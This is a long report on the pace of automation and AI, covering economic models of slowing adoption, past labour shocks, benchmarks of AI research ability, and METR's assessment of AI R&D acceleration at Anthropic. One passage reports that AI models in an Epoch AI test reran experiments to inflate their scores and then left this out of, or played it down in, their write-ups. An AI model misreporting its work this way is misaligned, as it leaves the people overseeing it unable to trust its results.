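When both problems are present, companies automate too fast even by the standard of economic efficiency. A company compares profits in different years using the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow. Suppose that postponing a machine would give a displaced worker an extra $1,000 now and cost $1,500 in five years. At a 4% interest rate, that future cost is equivalent to about $1,230 today, so the delay looks wasteful. A worker who is behind on the rent and would willingly pay 20% for a loan would value the same cost at about $600 today,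 which makes the delay worthwhile, but the company does not take this into account.

Using American data, Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a government should slow automation so that it reaches its halfway point in 22 years instead of 16. The required tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and ends by year 25. It benefits displaced workers as much as a 0.80% rise in consumption would. Other workers lose 0.19%, later generations lose 0.08%, and society as a whole gains 0.20%. These effects are small, but giving each displaced worker the same benefit in cash would cost about $20,000.

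The case may be weaker for AI that works with language. Beraja and Zorzi point out that robots and automated checkouts tend to displace people with little savings, while language AI tends to affect better-paid workers who can borrow more easily.

### Slower use or slower invention

Lehr and Restrepo also favour gradual change, but mainly on grounds of fairness, because an extra dollar does more good for somebody whose wage has just collapsed. Their model divides the economy into "islands", each a type of job or product. On some islands, a machine that can do the same work becomes available and gets cheaper every year. Wages there fall with the machine's price, because no employer will pay a worker more than the machine costs. If workers leave these islands at a rate *α*, a share *e*^(−*αt*) remains after *t* years.

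The best tax on a machine in a given year is

*τ* = Σ (*ℓw*/*m*) × (*χ*/*χ̄* − 1) × (−∂ln *w*/∂ln *k*)

added up over the islands. Here *ℓw* is an island's wage bill and *m* is spending on the machine. The ratio *χ*/*χ̄* is the social value of an extra dollar on that island compared with the average, and the last factor is the percentage by which wages there fall when use of the machine, *k*, rises by 1%. As workers leave the affected islands, there are fewer people for the tax to help, and in the long run it should be zero.

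Here too, the key condition is that workers move slowly out of the affected jobs. At a rate of 2.7% a year, 76% would still be in those jobs after ten years, leaving aside retirement, compared with 14% at a rate of 20% a year. For the automation of routine work in the United States since the 1980s, the best tax starts at 7–16%, depending on how well workers can save and share risks, and then declines. Without the tax, workers in the affected jobs lose the equivalent of 1–3% of their consumption, while everyone else gains 8%. With it, the affected workers break even or gain up to 1%, and everyone else gains 6–7%.

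Lehr and Restrepo find a case against slowing AI research. When they rerun history with the technology itself improving at half the speed but reaching the same final level, welfare falls by 0.42% for routine automation and 0.05% for Chinese imports, even with no tax in place. Slower invention makes every use of a machine more expensive and raises no money, whereas a small tax discourages only the least valuable uses and raises money for the government to hand back. If the best tax is already in force, faster invention always increases welfare in this model.

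So the model supports slowing adoption rather than development, as Acemoglu and Lensman's model did for different reasons. But neither historical episode involved a technology that might replace most workers. A tax on use is also a practical alternative only if a government can identify the technology and act before the damage is done.

### Wages and the time to invest

Workers take time to change jobs, and it also takes years to build the factories, power stations and computers that make human work more valuable. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats wages as the outcome of a race between automation and this kind of investment. It defines AGI as AI that can perform every task people can.

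In their model, all work consists of small tasks of varying complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that keeps rising. Production needs all the tasks, so a surplus of one is little use without the others. Automation affects wages in two ways. It increases output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and it crowds people into fewer tasks, which makes human labour less scarce. Investment in machines favours workers because it makes human labour scarcer again. Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them only while

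*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh start with *K* at 4.6, *L* at 1 and *Φ* at 61%. If nobody invested any more, workers would lose their advantage when *Φ* reached 4.6/5.6, or 82%. Their wage formula gives these changes from the starting wage:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital unchanged | Capital doubled | Capital quadrupled |
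|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −17% | +56% | +136% |
| 80% | −56% | +19% | +155% |
| 90% | −64% | −63% | +22% |

Wages fall by more than half if an economy reaches 80% automation before its capital stock has grown, but end up 19% higher than at the start if its capital has doubled by then.

Korinek and Suh also work out how fast automation can go in the long run if some human tasks always remain. They assume that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by a constant proportion each year. Wages collapse if that proportion is above (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*)/*η*, where *A* is productivity, *ρ* the rate at which people discount the future, *δ* the rate at which capital wears out and *η* people's aversion to risk. With the values in the paper, this is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year. Faster automation increases wage growth up to half that rate, 9%, and reduces it between 9% and 18%. These figures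 are far too high to use as limits on automation, since they describe an economy that can sustain growth of 18% a year. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even if the human share shrinks by only 1% a year. Automating research has the opposite effect and can raise wages again after a collapse.

If machines eventually do everything, slower automation only postpones the fall in wages. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Either way, wages end at the same low level, equal to what a machine earns for the same work. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse and don't start to recover until around year nine,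 which is longer than most people's savings would last.

A government could hold automation back to keep wages growing. In the 20-year case, it would not need to act until year 14. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced.

### What past shocks cost

The models keep the final state fixed and change only the speed. In history, speed never changes alone, so past shocks can show how much displacement harms workers and for how long, but they give only indirect evidence about the effects of speed.

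Telephone operator was once one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. The switches reached different cities in different years, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares women in cities that had just changed over with women in cities that had not. Most operators' jobs disappeared, but later generations of young women were as likely to be employed as earlier ones. Growth in clerical and service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, made up for the loss.

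The operators themselves did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to trace individual women from one census to the next. Ten years later, former operators in the affected cities were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. Total employment can therefore hold up while the people who held the old jobs suffer lasting harm. These women were harmed even though the national change was slow by the standards of AI. But the study doesn't show how much a longer transition would have helped, because it compares cities that automated with cities that had not yet done so, rather than fast changes with slow ones.

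Competition from China came faster, with American imports from China tripling in a few years. The economist David Autor, with David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and others, followed the Social Security records of people who worked in manufacturing and other industries in 1991. They compared workers whose industries later faced many Chinese imports with similar workers whose industries faced few. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of troubles within American industry, they used the growth of the same imports in other rich countries. Lehr and Restrepo report that by 2007 the average exposed worker had lost half a year's earnings relative to unexposed workers. The loss was still growing 16 years after the competition began, which is why they infer such a low rate of escape. They estimate that workers in the segments that imports wiped out were only 1.6% of the workforce and lost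 the equivalent of 10–12% of their consumption, while everyone else gained 0.6%.

Comparing layoffs in good and bad times is the nearest thing to a test of speed. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men were under 50 and had held their jobs for at least three years, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012). Over the next 20 years, men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. Both figures discount future losses at 5% a year.

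If rapid automation puts enough people out of work to weaken the whole labour market, it therefore causes more dismissals and makes each one more costly. Suppose that in the invented occupation the five-year decline happens in a strong labour market and the two-year decline in a weak one. The faster decline then causes a third more dismissals, 422,000 instead of 315,000, and nearly triples the total loss, from about 440,000 years of earnings to about 1.2 million. A single occupation of this size would not raise national unemployment enough to weaken the labour market that much, but many shrinking together could.

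Recessions are an imperfect guide to how AI would affect workers, because a recession reduces demand for almost every kind of work at once, while a boom driven by AI might increase demand for the work AI cannot do.

### When AI can also do the next job

Every estimate of the value of slow change depends on displaced workers having other jobs to move into. Levy Yeyati assumes that automation does not reach the part of the economy that takes in displaced workers, and in Lehr and Restrepo's model, the islands that automation has not disrupted stay that way. When telephone operators' jobs were automated, the next generation of workers found clerical work instead, which is among the things AI does well.

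If AI shrinks many occupations at the same time, fewer workers will leave for other jobs, because there will be fewer jobs to move to. If the 4% leaving rate in the example falls to the 2% who retire, halving the occupation over 20 years would require dismissing about 168,000 people, instead of none at the 4% rate. Halving it over five years would require dismissing about 404,000. Halving it without dismissals would take 35 years.

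As long as some human work remains, the speed of change matters more when jobs are harder to find and more people are looking for them. If no human work remains, more time cannot help anyone into a new job. It can still let older workers reach retirement, give everyone longer to save, and give governments longer to arrange an income for people who will never work again.

AI may also spread differently from earlier machines. According to a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross, AT&T took nearly a century to automate switching because almost everything else the company did was organized around its operators. Even a narrow task is hard to automate when many others depend on it. This may slow AI too, but AI that could also do those other tasks would remove much of the obstacle.

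Steady progress in AI does not guarantee a steady loss of jobs. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), unemployment can rise gradually and then jump, even though AI's abilities improve smoothly. The jump happens in an economy where some companies use only machines and others only people, because a small improvement in AI can make all the human-only companies unprofitable at once. If real companies behave like this, a government could limit the pace of AI research without limiting the pace of layoffs. Employment statistics since 2023 can show whether a change has begun, but a gradual start would not rule out a later jump.

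### Reasons to accept fast change

The main argument against slowing AI down to protect wages is that a richer society can afford to look after the people who lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) gives a simple version, dividing workers into those whose work AI complements and those whom it can replace. Whenever AI raises total output, a tax on the first group can keep the second group's wages at their old level and still leave the first group better off than before. On this view, slowing AI down gives up money that could have paid for the protection.

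In the same model, compensating workers gets harder as the number of replaceable workers rises relative to the number whom AI helps, because the tax has to be higher. If AI can replace nearly everyone, most of the money would have to come from the owners of the machines. Governments also have to choose to pay. For each dollar that American workers lost to import competition or industrial robots, government transfers rose by about ten cents, according to estimates that Lehr and Restrepo cite. Workers with good reason to expect so little may sensibly prefer slower change, even if it means a smaller economy. Better retraining and income support would give them less reason to prefer it.

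Slow change can also keep people in jobs that have no future. Lehr and Restrepo find that if workers respond strongly to incentives, taxing machines to protect their wages also discourages them from leaving their jobs. The government should then withdraw the tax sooner, and in some cases eventually subsidise the machines. A long decline with no clear end is also hard to plan around. A clerk who might lose the job next year or in 20 years cannot easily tell whether retraining is worthwhile, and employers may put off reorganising for the same reason.

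Colombia faced a version of this choice in 1990, when its government decided to open the country to foreign trade. The government first planned to do this gradually, but officials came to fear that companies would not believe in the reform and that opponents would stop it halfway, so they brought down most of the barriers within two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that workers could leave the newly exposed industries at a rate of only about 3% a year. They calculate that such a sudden opening made sense only if the rate was closer to 20%, and that a quarter of the original protection should still have been in place ten years later. Their calculation does not include the risk that a slow reform would never be finished.

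When workers can save, Lehr and Restrepo's best policy holds back almost all routine automation for about five years, then allows it gradually. This has the same effect as announcing the technology in advance and promising not to use it until a stated date. Much of the benefit comes from workers knowing that date, because they can start saving and looking for other work before their wages fall. An unannounced delay of the same length would help them far less.

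## Controlled tests of whether AI can do research and paid work

How much warning workers and governments get depends partly on how close AI already is to doing people's jobs. AI research is the job that matters most for the pace of AI development. Researchers can test AI's abilities directly by giving it the same tasks as skilled people and comparing the results. These tests are easiest to build for work where success is easy to check, but success is hard to check in much valuable work.

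### The time horizon

METR expresses an AI model's ability as a length of time. It has skilled people do a collection of software and AI research tasks and records how long they take, and then each model attempts the same tasks. Models mostly complete tasks that take people minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results. A simple version of the curve is

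*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%, and this *h* is the model's time horizon. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not that it works unaided for 12 hours. It may finish much sooner than a person would. The tasks cover only programming and AI research, and The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

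When METR first published the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The newsletter Import AI (2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months, and the ninefold rise from o1 to GPT-5.2 took 12. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised data, estimates a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone.

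The speed-up began around the time companies released "reasoning" models. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best where a computer can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several measures of AI capability, but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

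METR's newest results show the same division. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially while judgement lagged. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. It rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

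### Too few hard tasks

To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks hard enough for models to fail. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had only 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the long tasks, METR had also guessed how long people would take instead of measuring it. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

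METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This was near the limit of what the tasks could measure. The upper end of the interval is 6.5 times the lower end, or about 2.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the uncertainty about this one model equals nearly 11 months of progress, which seriously limits the estimate's use in forecasting the next 12 months.

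METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the times people took to complete the tasks. If the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed better people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check. An analysis by Alexander Barry for METR (2026) found that most other reasonable ways of fitting the curve used to estimate horizons would lower the 50% horizons of recent models.

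Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that AI has only slightly more trouble with tasks that take people 30 minutes than with tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. If so, METR's chart makes the rise from GPT-4 to o1 look more impressive than it was, and the rise during 2025 was the larger achievement.

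It is also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean, because teams routinely divide large projects into smaller pieces, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. Cotra suggests that AI able to do 80-hour tasks consistently might make continuous progress on projects of any size, though probably with limits, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

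METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original data, no model completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons are far shorter on real work.

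### Research with a score to aim at

AI does best at research when someone else has chosen the problem and a score shows whether each attempt worked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight such problems, including choosing training data and improving existing models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding AI and limits, and *TasteVal* compared each model with the best human attempt.

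The main measure is efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20 to reach the same score, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by a human. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

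The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching results that experts can also reach. They are worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

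Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so that models had to work out what a good result would be. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop is not statistically significant with only four problems, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts had seen their scores.

### Research that needs a new idea

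In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a method as good as a recent human technique, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two models tested had never seen the technique, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. It also seems to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

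Both models had rerun nearly identical training until chance produced a better score. They recognised in their own records that this would inflate the results, yet Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable mentioned them only in passing. A company using such a model would have to pay people to check everything it reported. Newer models that had probably learned the human technique in training did better but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

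One technique is a small sample, and it was one that people had already found. A fairer comparison would include the many human projects that find nothing. In TasteVal, for example, Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a truly new component, but none of the human experts' solutions had one either. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. Prime Intellect likewise found that no AI produced a fundamentally new method in a separate contest to speed up the training of a small model.

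In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the AI no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

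The model did all the engineering. It read the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Its first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but it dropped the most ambitious one within ten hours, based on small tests. It stopped with more than half its model budget unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the model responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

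The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, so a fault in the original set-up is a less likely explanation.

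### How all three results can be true

Newer models explain only part of the difference. Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts in TasteVal, which is close to parity. The same model was therefore nearly as good as an expert at choosing experiments and far below one at producing a publishable study. The tests demanded different things:

| Test | Guidance while working | New idea needed | Who wrote the code |
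|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A score after each successful experiment | No | A separate AI |
| Epoch AI | A fixed measure of performance | Yes | The model under test |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Reviews by other AI systems | Yes | The model under test |

The pace of AI depends mainly on how much of a leading company's research resembles each row. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to quickly make existing systems more efficient, but they think the unaided parts of research will hold back everything else. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project a hundredfold. The other half still takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the project a hundredfold, the whole project goes about nine times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research, and outside tests cannot settle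 it. Evidence from inside the companies might. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined such evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests paid work outside AI research. AI systems receive the instructions and files from real freelance projects, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as what a professional delivered. The projects include architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications, according to a July issue of Import AI (2026). The best model succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

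Someone still has to check the AI's work, so a 41% success rate reduces a client's need for freelancers by less than 41%. Suppose checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, and a person redoes every failed project. At a 2.5% success rate, using AI increases total human time by 7.5%, while at 41.3% it cuts that time by 31%. AI saves this client no human time until its success rate passes 10%, but then it quickly becomes useful. This is another way that steady progress can cause a sudden loss of jobs.

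The index also leaves out much of what people are paid for. Freelance briefs come with the problem defined and the files attached, whereas employees often have to find out what a client wants, persuade colleagues and live with the consequences of a mistake. The index includes no physical work. Epoch AI's tests are somewhat closer to an ordinary job, because they use its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and mark models by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65% of the marks on average. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

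### Why not simply ask the people who use AI?

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Programmers who use AI on a task can't see how long it would have taken without it, and waiting for an answer or correcting one may feel easier than writing code.

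The slowdown finding is out of date. In results METR published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they used newer AI tools, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers would no longer submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing.

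METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by letting everybody use AI and varying the model. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released four months apart. The study is a pilot with a single task, and success on that task is easy to measure because it depends only on how fast the program runs. The study does not estimate how either group compares with people working without AI.

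### What clear tasks can show about AGI within a year

An AI that matched people at nearly all cognitive work would do well on well-specified tasks, so failing them would be good evidence that AGI is not close. Passing them is weaker evidence that AGI is close, because an AI that is far from AGI can pass too.

The earlier invented forecast gave a milestone a 16% chance of arriving within a year. Suppose a model would pass a well-specified test 90% of the time if the milestone were that close, and 70% of the time if it were not. A pass would raise the 16% to only about 20%, and a failure would lower it to 6%. For an open-ended research test, suppose the chances of passing are 60% and 5%. A pass would then raise the 16% to about 70%, and a failure would lower it to about 7%. A forecaster who saw a pass on the first test and a failure on the second, and treated them as independent evidence,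 would end up at about 9%.

The real results roughly follow this pattern, although the probabilities here are made up and the real failures may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues, like Epoch AI, saw their clearest failures in models from mid-2026, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. METR also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with stronger models. If the original authors started accepting the results, that would be a much better reason to expect AGI within a year than another doubling of the time horizon.

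## What observers found inside AI companies

AI companies can measure their own progress by scoring unreleased models, counting the experiments their staff run and tracking how much computing power each training run uses. Outsiders usually have to trust whatever a company chooses to publish. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine this kind of data directly, which produced the best public evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

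### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR also had access to the company's studies of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model, according to METR's own description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

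In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff involved, so it was apparently not unanimous.

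Reports can easily leave out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by describing Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, without mentioning the kind of task. AI is much weaker at open-ended research than at problems with a clear score, and METR's figure does not show how fast it is improving at such research.

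The main published evidence is a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score for comparing models over time. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index designed by Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimates of how much faster scores have risen since October 2025, and the last column here shows them as months of progress at the old pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Progress in a year, in months at the old pace |
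|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would be no surprise | 24 (16 or 36) |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x | 13 to 35 |
| Index, all developers' models | 1.4x | 17 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. The low end of the wider range is hardly any acceleration. So the index makes a speed-up likely, but it can't by itself establish a doubling.

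METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when the index covers all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its later improvement look too steep and mean the 1.9x figure is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress and don't undermine the 1.9x figure.

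### One jump or a steeper slope

The estimate depends heavily on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Anthropic's documentation for a recent small model put the acceleration at about 1.7x. Including newer internal models, whose scores outsiders can't check, raised the figure to about 1.9x.

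The difference matters because training a much larger model gives a company a one-off gain, whereas AI that speeds up research should keep raising the pace of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph to compare the two possibilities. The commenter found that a jump alone does not fit the data, but that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

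The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If 25 of the latest 29 points came from steady growth and the other four from a jump, the graph would rise 25 points in the coming year, still well above the old rate. This reading weakens METR's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. An informal reanalysis of a few points can't settle the matter, though an unpublished graph might.

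### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled, each year now brings an extra year of progress at the old pace, and AI would account for about 0.8 of that extra year by this guess.

Other causes probably contributed more than AI when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. But a company can also improve faster by hiring better people, organising its work better or finding an unusually good idea. Separating these effects from AI's requires detailed evidence from inside the company.

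Most of that evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold secrets that might help its rivals move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing what important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers cannot see why METR settled on 80% rather than 40%.

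Mowshowitz thinks METR's full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to share publicly. He may be right, but METR also reports that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. A better reason to take the conclusion seriously is that it surprised the people who reached it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

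### Productive staff do not mean equally fast progress

Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the staff who use it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition, under which a fourfold uplift means that a company would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking.

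A company with such staff would not improve its models four times as fast. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which uses scarce chips. A three-week training run still takes three weeks, even if its code took an hour to write instead of a day. Part of the growth in AI capability also comes from buying more chips, which doesn't happen faster just because researchers work faster.

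Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model of this. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. In the model, better algorithms come from labour and experiments, which matter equally:

*A* = √(*L* × *C*)

Here *A* is the rate at which algorithms improve, *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments, each relative to its old level. If staff become four times as productive and computing power for experiments stays on its old path, algorithms improve √4 = 2 times as fast.

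The effect on overall progress is smaller still. In the earlier figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows 2.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 11.25-fold a year, where the factor of 3 comes from better algorithms. If algorithms improve twice as fast, their efficiency grows 3² = 9-fold a year, and effective compute grows 33.75-fold.

Suppose capability rises by the same amount whenever effective compute multiplies by a given factor. The new pace is then ln 33.75 / ln 11.25, or about 1.45 times the old one. Staff are four times as productive, but progress speeds up by less than half. The same calculation gives these results for other uplifts:

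| Productivity of staff | Rate at which algorithms improve | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.0x |
| 100x | 10x | 5.1x |

Even these speed-ups fade unless the uplift keeps growing, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would take a labour uplift of 4x to 9x at the start, and might take about 10x after several months of faster progress.

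The formula is only a rough guide. If experiments matter more than labour, so that *L* is raised to the power of one-quarter instead of one-half, a fourfold uplift raises the overall pace by only about a fifth. AI could also reduce the computing power that research needs by choosing better experiments. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human experts to reach the same results. A company whose AI did that across all its research would gain more than the table shows.

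### How large the uplift is

Estimates of the uplift at Anthropic vary widely. In the spring of 2026 the company suggested that its staff were about four times as productive with Mythos. The Redwood Research author thought a gain that large was very unlikely under the demanding definition. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x. These reports fit the tenfold uplift in Cotra's calculation, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) warned in February that such estimates "can be quite unreliable".

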